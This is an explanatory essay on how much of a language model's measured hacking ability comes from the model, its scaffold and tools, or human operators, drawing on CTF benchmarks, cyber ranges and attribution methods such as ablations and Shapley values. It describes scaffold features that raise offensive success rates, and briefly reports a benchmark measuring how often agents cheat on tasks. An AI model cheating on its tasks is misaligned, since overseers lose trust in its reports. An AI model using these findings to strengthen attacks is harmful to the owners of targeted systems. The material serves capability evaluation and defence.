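# Judging a language model's ability to carry out cyberattacks: the model, its scaffold and tools, and the human operator

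## What does it mean to say that a language model can hack?

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since about 2023, AI companies, government institutes and security firms have tested how well such programs can attack computer systems or help people attack them. The results matter for deciding who should have access to a model and how quickly defenders need to repair their software. The public usually hears only that an AI found a flaw and exploited it.

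That sentence leaves out who chose the target, who narrowed down the code to be searched, which other programs ran, how many attempts failed and who checked the result. On 21 October 2026, for example, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. The headline credits only AI, but the article says researchers found the flaws "partly with an OpenAI model". *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, asked for the audit. The foundation had known about the underlying flaw since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Calif, a security firm, started work on 30 July with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of its researchers identified an exploitable form of the flaw on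 11 August. A second firm, Wiz, found the other flaw independently.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) names OpenAI and Wiz among those who verified the result. It is a little unclear which model was used, since Krazit describes the program behind the audit as a route to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. Neither Sabin nor Tom's Hardware reports how many attempts failed.

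Headline writers also disagree about who the hacker is. In July 2026 the firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to build an attack that takes control of a standard WordPress site without a password. Techzine credited the model, in *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, while Infosecurity Magazine credited the people, in *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. Both are defensible. The model worked for just over ten hours at a cost of about $25, but people had picked WordPress, specified the kind of attack they wanted, adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, and set a maximum of four agents and a minimum of six hours. Arghire (2026) credited the software around the model in another headline, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. Dividing the credit among the model, the people and the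 software requires its own methods, which depend on some basic vocabulary.

### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an attack

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that somebody could exploit or trigger. It can be a programming mistake, but CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as a system's design and as late as its deployment. An exploit is the method or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

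A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people able to fix it do not yet know about. Business Standard's *Google reports its first discovery of a zero-day exploit* explains that the name comes from the "zero days" they have had to repair it. Once they know, it becomes a known flaw, and a public description and a repaired version of the software often follow. Both can help an attacker whose target has not installed the repair. They can also help a model under test, since the description may be in its prompt or its training data. The PHP case does not fit neatly into either category, because the maintainers knew of a defect for two years without knowing how anyone could exploit it.

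That two-year gap also separates two jobs that headlines tend to treat as one. Vulnerability discovery means finding the flaw, and exploit development means turning it into a working attack. Language models have been better at discovery. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026). A year earlier, 55% of models had failed its basic discovery tasks and 93% had failed exploit development. In 2026 every model it tested completed the discovery tasks, but only half produced working exploits. Forescout sells security products and designed the tasks itself, so the exact rates deserve some caution, though the difference between the two jobs is probably a more reliable finding.

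An attack on an organisation usually has further stages around these two:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker learns which machines and programs the target runs.
- **Discovery:** the attacker finds a weakness in one of them.
- **Exploit development:** the attacker turns the weakness into a way in.
- **Movement through the network:** the attacker goes from the first machine to others, often collecting passwords and permissions on the way.
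- **Objective:** the attacker steals data, locks files for ransom or disrupts a service.

Real attackers skip stages when they can (somebody with a stolen password may not need an exploit). Security professionals also divide attacks much more finely. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) follows ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the non-profit organisation MITRE, which in its April 2024 version listed 14 broad aims, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. The benchmark's 15 challenges involve every aim but only a small sample of the techniques. A model can do well at one stage and make no progress at the next, so a claim that it "can hack" needs to specify the stage.

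### How a program that writes text comes to act

On its own, a language model cannot open a file or connect to a server. It needs a scaffold, which many sources call a harness. This is the software that runs the model as an agent by supplying prompts, memory, access to tools and checks on the result. A tool is a program the agent can call, such as a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), a debugger or a network scanner. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes the language model as a core component of an agent but not the whole of it.

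The mechanism is a loop. In 3CB's version, the first message to the model sets out the problem. The scaffold then treats each reply as an action, carries it out on a sealed-off computer and sends the effects back as the next message. Suppose the task is to add up the March receipts in a folder:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, the available tools (here only a shell) and the format for writing a command.
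2. The model writes a command that lists the files. The scaffold recognises the command, runs it and adds the output, forty file names, to the text.
3. The model reads the longer text and writes a command to open the file for March. The scaffold runs it and returns an error, because the file is compressed.
4. The model writes a command to unpack the file and print its contents. The scaffold returns 31 rows of dates and amounts.
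5. The model writes a one-line program that sums the amounts. The scaffold runs it and returns the total.
6. The model writes the total as its final answer. The scaffold compares this with a stored figure, records a success and stops.

The model wrote the text, including the decision to unpack the file, and the scaffold carried out every action on the computer. The scaffold also kept a record of earlier steps and included it in the model's input each time. Without that record, the model would have had no information that it had already listed the files. The same model might well have failed if the scaffold had left out the error message in step 3. The comparison in step 6 is an oracle, an automatic check that shows the agent or the tester whether an attempt worked. If the scaffold had reported a mismatch and allowed another try, the oracle would have helped the agent as well as scored it.

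Replacing the folder with a deliberately vulnerable web server and the total with a secret string turns the same loop into a hacking test. The loop's design affects the score. 3CB ran 14 models in 80 agent set-ups and found that performance varied greatly with subtle changes to the prompt and the environment. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly because safety filters blocked much of their work, so their low scores are weak evidence of their skill. Strictly speaking, a result therefore describes a configuration, meaning one specified combination of model, scaffold, tools, information, computing budget and human direction. Human direction covers everything a person supplies, from the target and the plan to hints, corrections and verification.

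### Four things a test may measure

Tests differ in how much of the configuration they include, and each choice answers a different question.

| What the test measures | What it includes | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model | A model and a written question | What does the model know, and what can it produce in a single reply? |
| The model in a scaffold | The model with its loop, tools, memory and checks | Can this system finish a task without help during the run? |
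| That system with a person | The agent and somebody who directs or corrects it | How much more can this person do with the system than without it? |
| An organisation using the system | Staff, money, access and procedures as well | What can this organisation achieve, how often and at what cost? |

Tests of the bare model look like exams. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends them for measuring the depth and breadth of a model's security knowledge. But the best models now score close to full marks on many of them, as *CyberCertBench* (2026) notes, so the scores no longer distinguish between strong models. Knowledge also does not guarantee performance. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) asked language models 3,992 questions about hacking techniques, half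 of them single-choice and half open-ended. On the open-ended half, the models were poor at applying what they knew to a particular scenario, which an attacker has to do constantly.

Testing a model in a scaffold is closer to real hacking, but the scaffold can also limit what the model achieves. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, describes knowledge tests and agent tasks in which the agent had only two basic tools, a Bash shell and a Python shell. The report acknowledges that many real tasks also call for specialised analysis programs, memory, planning and retrieval. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) treats its own results as likely lower bounds because a better scaffold or better elicitation (testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance) could raise them substantially.

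Much of what people say about "the model" is about the model in a scaffold. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which is about as strong a claim as anyone has made for a model. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this level applies when a model can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems. "Independently" can only mean without a person, since a model cannot exploit anything without software around it.

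Adding a person changes the measure to uplift, which is how much better people perform with the AI than without it. The WordPress case shows what a skilled team achieved with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but it doesn't measure uplift because nobody tested what the same team could do in the same ten hours without the model. A novice with the same subscription might not have known what to ask for, or might have done just as well by copying the prompt, and finding out would require a study with human participants.

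The PHP discovery came from whole organisations. Calif worked within Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program to find and repair flaws in open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement starts in consultation with a project's maintainers, and security engineers review findings before the maintainers see them. The firm Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the opening effort. The discovery is good evidence of what such an alliance can do, but much weaker evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do alone, just as a low score with two shells is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

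### Three kinds of test

Automated hacking is older than language models. Xu and colleagues trace it to the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, a contest by the US defence research agency DARPA in which programs found and exploited flaws on their own. Early tests of language models consisted largely of questions in a chat window. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has followed the field since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how testing progressed from chat-based probing to capture-the-flag tasks and then to simulated attacks on whole networks. Testers adopted harder tasks as models gained tools and the earlier tests became too easy for them.

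A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise in which the player recovers a hidden string, the "flag", from a vulnerable system. The format dates from the 1993 DEF CON hacker conference. It suits automated testing because a program can check the string instantly. Testers usually grade the tasks by how much skill a human would need to solve them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each task tests a particular skill in isolation, and the player knows from the start that there is something to find.

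Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether an agent can combine the skills to carry out a multi-step attack from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has a foothold. A score like this does not settle whether the model provides a meaningful means of attack.

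Tests on real software are more realistic but less controlled. Some, such as CyberGym, measure whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, so the tester can check its results against a known answer. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, while the standard, general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

Others search for flaws that nobody has reported. Forescout found four zero-days in OpenNDS, a widely used network program, including one in code that its own researchers had already analysed by hand. It used single prompts, an open-source agent framework called RAPTOR and its own extensions, so the result applies to that combination. These searches have no flag to recover, so somebody has to check that each finding is real. Sabin notes that many AI-generated reports have turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms, which makes this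 checking a substantial job. The tester also does not know how many flaws the software contains, so they cannot calculate a success rate from the four discoveries.

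## How can credit for an exploit be divided?

Techzine credited GPT-5.6 Sol with the WordPress exploit, and Infosecurity Magazine credited the researchers. Credit can be divided numerically, such as 70% for the model and 30% for everything else, only after somebody names a configuration to compare with.

Credit can't be divided by removing each component and seeing how much of the result is lost, because every necessary component, even the power supply, would get 100%. An agent does nothing without a model, and a model without tools can only write text, which doesn't affect the target, so the model and the tools would each get all the credit.

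The comparison needs a reference configuration, which is a complete set-up that somebody could have used instead, such as last year's model in the same scaffold. The choice of reference can greatly change how much credit the model gets. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test unrelated to security, in which agents download and clean trade records. Two leading models averaged 97.5 points out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The models therefore get credit for all 97.5 points if the reference has nothing in the model's place, but for only 0.7 if the reference is the script. The script scored almost as well because the scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results.

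### Explaining one success and predicting others

The right reference depends on why somebody is asking. An investigator wants to explain a success that has already happened. For the WordPress exploit, that means asking what would have happened with a different model but the same target, prompt and ten hours. A government deciding who may use a model wants to predict what access would change. Its prediction has to allow for other users, who will choose other targets and write better or worse prompts. People without access will find alternatives, such as an older model or their own labour, so the prediction should use those alternatives as its reference.

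An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose a tester gives an agent many exploit-development tasks and varies the model (old or new), the scaffold (plain or better) and the human direction (no expert or an expert). The agent succeeds at these rates:

| | Plain scaffold, no expert | Better scaffold, no expert | Plain scaffold, expert | Better scaffold, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
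| **Old model** | 5% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| **New model** | 30% | 50% | 45% | 70% |

The full package raises the success rate from 5% to 70%, a gain of 65 percentage points. Out of 100 attempts with the full package, 70 succeed. With the old model in place of the new one, only 25 would have. If we assume that any attempt that succeeds with the old model would also succeed with the new one, then 45 of the 70 successes, or 64%, depended on the new model. The same reasoning gives 36% for the scaffold and 29% for the expert. These figures add up to 129% because some successes depended on more than one component and are counted more than once.

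The predicted gain from access to the new model depends on the user. It is 25 points for a user with a plain scaffold and no expert, but 45 points for a team with both the better scaffold and the expert. If nine in ten users were the first kind and the rest the second, the average gain would be 27 points. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of the proportion of each kind of user, which no analysis of a single exploit can supply.

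### Removing or swapping one component

The simplest experiment is an ablation, in which the tester removes one component and measures the loss. In the example, the tester could start from the full package and return one component at a time to its reference setting. Going back to the old model lowers the score by 45 points, going back to the plain scaffold lowers it by 25, and removing the expert lowers it by 20. These losses add up to 90 points, although the full package gained only 65. Adding each component alone to the reference setup gives gains of 25, 5 and 5 points, which add up to only 35. Both figures for the scaffold are correct, because it adds 5 points to the reference setup and 25 when the new model and the expert are already in place.

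Ablations can also miss the value of a component that has a substitute. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult programming tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programmers. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell alone changed the result by at most one task. Each can probably do much of what the other does, so these results don't show that the model could have managed with both removed.

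A component may also be idle during the test. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes a scaffold for medical tasks with three parts that can be switched off separately: planning, the way the model finds its tools, and the summarising of old messages. Summarising starts only when a conversation grows long, so switching it off would make no difference on short tasks, and somebody could wrongly conclude that it was useless.

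A tester can't simply delete a model or a whole scaffold, so the usual experiment is a swap, which replaces one component with a rival and keeps everything else the same. The dispute over whether smaller models could have found what Claude Mythos Preview found is partly about a swap of this kind. The main difficulty is that the same configuration often gives different results when it runs twice. Liu and Han therefore repeated runs with nothing changed and used these reruns as a yardstick. They tested seven models in three scaffolds and counted how many of the 45 tasks switched between success and failure:

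- A rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median.
- A different scaffold also changed 13%.
- A different model changed 26%.

Without the reruns, the second figure would have looked like an effect of the scaffold. Scaffolds also need to be compared on equal terms. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so much of a difference between scaffolds could come from how carefully each was connected.

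### Testing every combination

In a full factorial design, the tester runs every combination, so they don't have to choose between starting at the top and starting at the bottom. Statisticians call each thing that varies a factor and each of its settings a level. The invented example has three factors with two levels each, so there are eight combinations.

A factor's main effect is the average change from switching it, across all combinations of the other factors. Switching to the new model adds 25, 40, 35 or 45 points, depending on the scaffold and the expert, so its main effect is 36.25 points. The scaffold's main effect is 16.25 points and the expert's is 13.75.

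An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Without the expert, the better scaffold adds 5 points to the old model and 20 to the new one, an interaction of 15 points. With the expert, it adds 15 and 25, an interaction of 10. One possible reason the old model gains less is that the better scaffold passes on detailed debugger output, which is of little use to a model that can't interpret it.

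The interaction between model and scaffold can be strong enough to reverse a result. In Liu and Han's main set of about 450 programming tasks, the scaffold OpenCode trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 points when it ran the model Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led one of those rivals by 14 points on the 45 difficult tasks. A plausible cause of the deficit with Qwen is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when a reply exceeded a length limit. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. The lead with DeepSeek is less certain, because it shrank to under 2 points on the larger set.

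The drawback of a factorial design is the number of runs it needs. Wang and colleagues tested five models with five scaffolds on 107 tasks and repeated each combination three times, for 8,025 runs. Ten factors with two levels each would make 1,024 combinations, even without repetition. Testers can instead run a balanced subset. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns the training of agents, describes a subset in which, for any two components, every pair of settings appears equally often. This takes much less computing, but with so small a subset testers can mistake an interaction for a main effect.

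### Dividing the total with Shapley values

A factorial experiment produces several figures for each component, but people who ask about credit usually want one. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each component a single figure, and these figures add up to the total gain. To calculate it, evaluators start from the reference configuration, add the components one at a time, and credit each with the gain that occurs when it is added. Because that gain depends on the order, they average it over all possible orders.

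For a component *i* in a set *N* of *n* components, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here *C* is a group of components already in place, |*C*| is its size and *v*(*C*) is the success rate with that group. The term in square brackets is the gain from adding *i*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group *C* comes before *i*. With three components, each component joins first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. When it joins second, each of the other two components comes before it in half of those orders.

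| Component | Gain when added first | Gain when added second | Gain when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 25 | 40 after the scaffold, 35 after the expert | 45 | 35.8 |
| Better scaffold | 5 | 20 after the model, 15 after the expert | 25 | 15.8 |
| Expert | 5 | 15 after the model, 15 after the scaffold | 20 | 13.3 |

For the model, the sum is 25/3 + 40/6 + 35/6 + 45/3 = 35.8. The three values add up to 65 points before rounding, so the model's share of the gain is 35.8/65, or 55%.

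This is a fair way to divide the total, but the averaging hides how much each component's contribution depends on the others. Changes made one at a time produce only 35 of the 65 points. The other 30 appear only when components work together, and the formula splits each pair's joint gain equally, whatever each component did. The scaffold's average of 15.8 points is also a poor guide to what a particular user would gain. The better scaffold would add 5 points for a beginner with the old model and 25 for a team with the new model and an expert. Those two figures are much more useful than the average for deciding whether to publish the scaffold.

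The result also depends on the list of components. A tester who counted the scaffold's memory and tools as separate components could get a different value for the model, even with the same agent. The values also divide up only the gain over the reference, so the reference's own 5% success rate isn't credited to any component.

Researchers have applied Shapley values to the parts of agents. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides credit among modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and *AgentSHAP* (2025) does the same for an agent's tools. An exact calculation for n tools requires testing on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, or about a million for 20 tools, so *AgentSHAP* estimates the values by random sampling.

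### Dividing the variation instead

Variance decomposition starts from a different quantity. It divides up the differences among all the scores in an experiment, where the Shapley value divides the gain from one configuration to another. Wang and colleagues write the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on repetition *σ* as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

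The first term is the average of all scores. The next two are how far the model and the scaffold each depart from that average, *γ* is their interaction, and *ε* is the variation between repetitions. Squaring each term after the first and adding up the squares over all runs gives a sum for each source of variation. If the tester ran every combination equally often, these sums add up to the total variation, and dividing each sum by that total gives the source's share.

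In the invented example, the model accounts for 72% of the variation, the scaffold for 14%, the expert for 10% and all the interactions together for 4%. The interaction share is low even though 30 of the 65 points needed more than one change. This is because main effects are averages over all the combinations, so they include most of the joint gains, and squaring shrinks the share of the remainder further. A low interaction share is therefore poor evidence that the components work independently.

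The shares also depend heavily on which models are tested. Suppose the tester replaces the old model with a rival whose success rate is two percentage points higher than the new model's in every combination. The share of the variation attributed to the choice of model drops from 72% to 0.5%, even though the new model is as good as before, because the experiment no longer includes a weak model for comparison.

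In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and split the variation in whether each attempt succeeded by source. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction of model and scaffold for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation among individual attempts. All nine combinations of model and scaffold solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so the models had little room to differ, and the 2.7% does not mean that a model contributes 2.7% of a solution. The scaffolds were also all complete, working products, so the experiment does not show what happens without one.

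### Scaffold effects outside security

None of the studies in this part concerned cyberattacks. Scaffold comparisons on cyber tasks are more direct evidence about exploits, but the general studies help show how much the estimates depend on the design.

Wang and colleagues found that the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation on medical tasks, while Dan and colleagues found less than 1%. Most of this disagreement probably arises because the two groups calculated shares of different totals. Wang and colleagues averaged scores over tasks before dividing up the variation, which removes the differences between easy and hard tasks. If we exclude the variation due to the task and the unexplained variation from Dan and colleagues' figures, the scaffold and its interaction with the model make up about 20% of the rest, so the two results no longer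 look contradictory, although the calculations aren't strictly comparable.

The model tends to matter more when a wider range of models is compared. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks and finds that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. Differences between benchmarks account for 75% of the variation in scores.

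Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order on tau-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. They ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation and the model for 0.8%. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score from 0.667 to 0.400, a swing of 0.267. But when they reran another model in one scaffold with nothing changed, its score moved by 0.133, so half of a swing that size could be noise. GPT-4o's swing was also the largest of the three, each measured between a model's best and worst scaffolds, and picking extremes exaggerates differences. The same scaffold came last for all three models, which is more convincing evidence of a real effect.

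A scaffold can also explain little of the overall variation in scores and still have large effects, in opposite directions, on individual models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on safety benchmarks and found that the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. One of the scaffolds splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and merges the answers. On questions that test whether a model flatters its user, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, it lowered safety scores by 7.3 points, so the average would not have predicted Llama 4's gain.

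Some scaffolds shift models' scores more than others. *ShellBench* (2026) compares eleven models' scores on everyday computer tasks in each of five scaffolds with each model's average across all five. The typical difference from that average ranged from 1.4 points in one scaffold to 4.7 in another.

These interactions can change rankings, since a scaffold may help some models more than others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures inter-scaffold reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when different scaffolds put the same models in a similar order on the same tasks. Across nine benchmarks, it ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. These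 estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

The same benchmarks were much better at ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold. The reliability of those rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994, while for the models themselves it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding tasks doesn't close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

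$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

where *σ*²<sub>M</sub> is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *σ*²<sub>MA</sub> is the variance due to their interaction with scaffolds and *n*<sub>a</sub> is the number of scaffolds. More tasks leave all three unchanged, so only more scaffolds can help. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues calculate that an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 to just 0.153.

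Many comparisons test each model in only one scaffold, usually the one made by the model's own developer. They can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, although they do give each model the software designed for it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often seven agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, and acknowledges that the model and its native scaffold are "confounded by construction". It therefore also tests two of the models in a shared scaffold. GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose by 4.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper concludes that the scaffold does not explain the differences between models. That may be right, but the two changes, if real, would bring these models about nine points closer together, and the other five agents were tested only in their native scaffolds.

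## How much do scaffolds and tools change the result?

On cyber tasks, the measured effect of changing the scaffold ranges from almost nothing to a doubling of the score. In one experiment from 2026, the same small model solved 7 of 33 hacking tasks in one scaffold and 15 in another. In another experiment, a different model solved 64 of 203 tasks in a plain scaffold and 66 in Claude Code. One likely reason is that each part of a scaffold corrects a particular kind of failure, so it only helps models that fail in that way.

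### What the parts of a scaffold do

The command interface runs what the model writes, so it must handle badly formatted commands, programs that never finish and programs that wait for typed input. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested four scaffold designs with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on *Cybench*, a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks. The first design asked the model for notes with each command, the second accepted only the command, the third kept a terminal open so that the model could reply to running programs, and the fourth added web search.

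The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits its memory. In a long hacking attempt, the record of earlier steps can outgrow the window. Many scaffolds then use compaction, in which the model summarises the older steps and continues from the summary. This keeps the run going, but if the summary leaves out a password the agent found, the agent may have to find it again.

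An agent can also waste a whole run on ideas that each look sensible, and planning helps with this. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that their simplest agent kept trying plausible but irrelevant approaches in its failed runs. They added a planner that first explores the target website and writes a plan of attack. The agent then tended to give up once the plan had clearly failed, after about 40 of its 50 permitted steps. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier scaffold that kept giving the model a summary of its possible routes of attack. The model's success rate on a cyber range rose from 20.0% to 42.9%, although the test had only 44 runs.

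Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and often its own context window. In Bouchari and colleagues' design, an evaluator reviews each proposed action and can send it back for improvement. Without a plan, the evaluator judged each action in isolation and couldn't tell whether the whole attempt made sense. It rejected 5% of actions on easy tasks and 18% on hard ones, and rejections were more common in attempts that failed. Adding both a planner and the evaluator increased the average run time from 337 seconds to 926.

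Installed security tools save the agent from having to find or write its own. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compares Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, with a version of Kali Linux that has more than 100 security tools already installed. The tests cover ten models and all 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench, which come from a student hacking competition. Kali raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points. In Kali, automatically written prompts and category-specific tips often lowered the success rate. Using different models to plan and carry out the attack brought no meaningful benefit.

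An oracle tells an agent whether its attempt worked, which corrects an agent that mistakes a failure for a success or abandons an attempt that nearly worked. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes one in CyberGym, where the agent has to write an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version. A server runs each submitted input on both versions. Unless the agent has marked the submission as final, the server returns the results, which the agent can use to improve its next attempt. A good score therefore doesn't show how the agent would do without this feedback.

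### A plain agent and a high-level one

In 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, showed that a low score can understate a model's ability. Earlier groups had tested language models on InterCode-CTF, a set of tasks from a contest for high-school students, and had blamed the poor results on weak models. Palisade's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported a success rate of 95%, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier work. It used a simple agent with ordinary command-line tools, prompts that asked the model to reason and plan, and several attempts at each task.

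The earlier scores had clearly underestimated what language models could do. But the improvement can't all be attributed to the scaffold, because Palisade also used newer models than some of the earlier groups, and repeated attempts raise the score of any agent that sometimes succeeds.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a much more specialised scaffold called Incalmo for attacks on networks of many computers. The model chooses a high-level action, such as scanning a network or taking over a particular machine, and Incalmo translates it into detailed commands. This helps a model that picks a sensible goal but makes mistakes in carrying it out. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports the Incalmo researchers' finding that existing systems running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not complete attacks across several machines. With Incalmo, even small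 models got further than larger models without it. But Incalmo also did work that the model would otherwise have had to do, so the successes are the combined result of the model and the scaffold.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *CyberEvolver* (2026) calculates that the best result in the original NYU CTF Bench paper was GPT-4's 10 out of 200 tasks, or 5%. In the comparison with Kali Linux, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 59% on the same benchmark. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so we can't attribute the 54-point gain to either one alone. The same problem arises with attacks on networks. Mythos Preview sometimes completed AISI's range "The Last Ones", but that range differs from the networks on which Incalmo was developed, so we can't tell how much of the progress came from better models.

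### The same model in different scaffolds

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the largest difference in the 2026 experiments when they ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. The model solved 15 tasks in Claude Code, 15 in Codex CLI (OpenAI's scaffold for programmers), 10 in Mistral's coding agent, 10 in a small scaffold called GCAI, and 7 in CAI, a framework built for security work. Running the model in Claude Code cost three times as much as running it in Codex CLI.

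The scaffolds also solved different tasks. GCAI took only a few minutes to solve two tasks on which Claude Code and Codex CLI both ran out of time. Working in parallel, the four scaffolds other than Mistral's solved 17 tasks between them without sharing findings, and 19 when they shared findings on a common "blackboard".

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues may be right that the best scaffold is a combination, but four scaffolds also get four attempts at each task, and one scaffold would probably solve more tasks with four attempts. The separate runs behind the combined total of 17 cost $8,841, enough for about five runs of Codex CLI. The two extra tasks from sharing could also be noise, since about 4 of the 33 outcomes would change at the median rate Liu and Han measured for plain reruns of programming tasks.

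The gap between 7 and 15 is harder to explain as noise, but CAI also had a limit of 100 turns, so the gap may partly reflect a smaller budget. The ranking is also less reliable because Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, develops the model as well as CAI and GCAI, and because GCAI had an advantage over the others on this benchmark. An automated process had repeatedly rewritten GCAI and kept the versions that did better on Cybench tasks.

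Bouchari and colleagues found no difference in the number of tasks solved. They selected 30 web-hacking tasks without public solutions, covering 14 types of flaw, and solved them by hand so they could see where agents went wrong. Their three agents, all running GPT-5, each solved 19 tasks, as did Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5.

However, the equal totals come from unequal numbers of attempts. Each of the three agents had three attempts per task and received credit if any attempt succeeded, while Claude Code had only one because of usage limits. Dividing each agent's number of successful runs by three gives the average number of tasks it would solve with a single attempt.

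| Agent | Tasks solved at least once | Successful runs | Average solved with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 15.0 |
| With an evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 16.7 |
| With a planner and an evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 17.7 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 19.0 |

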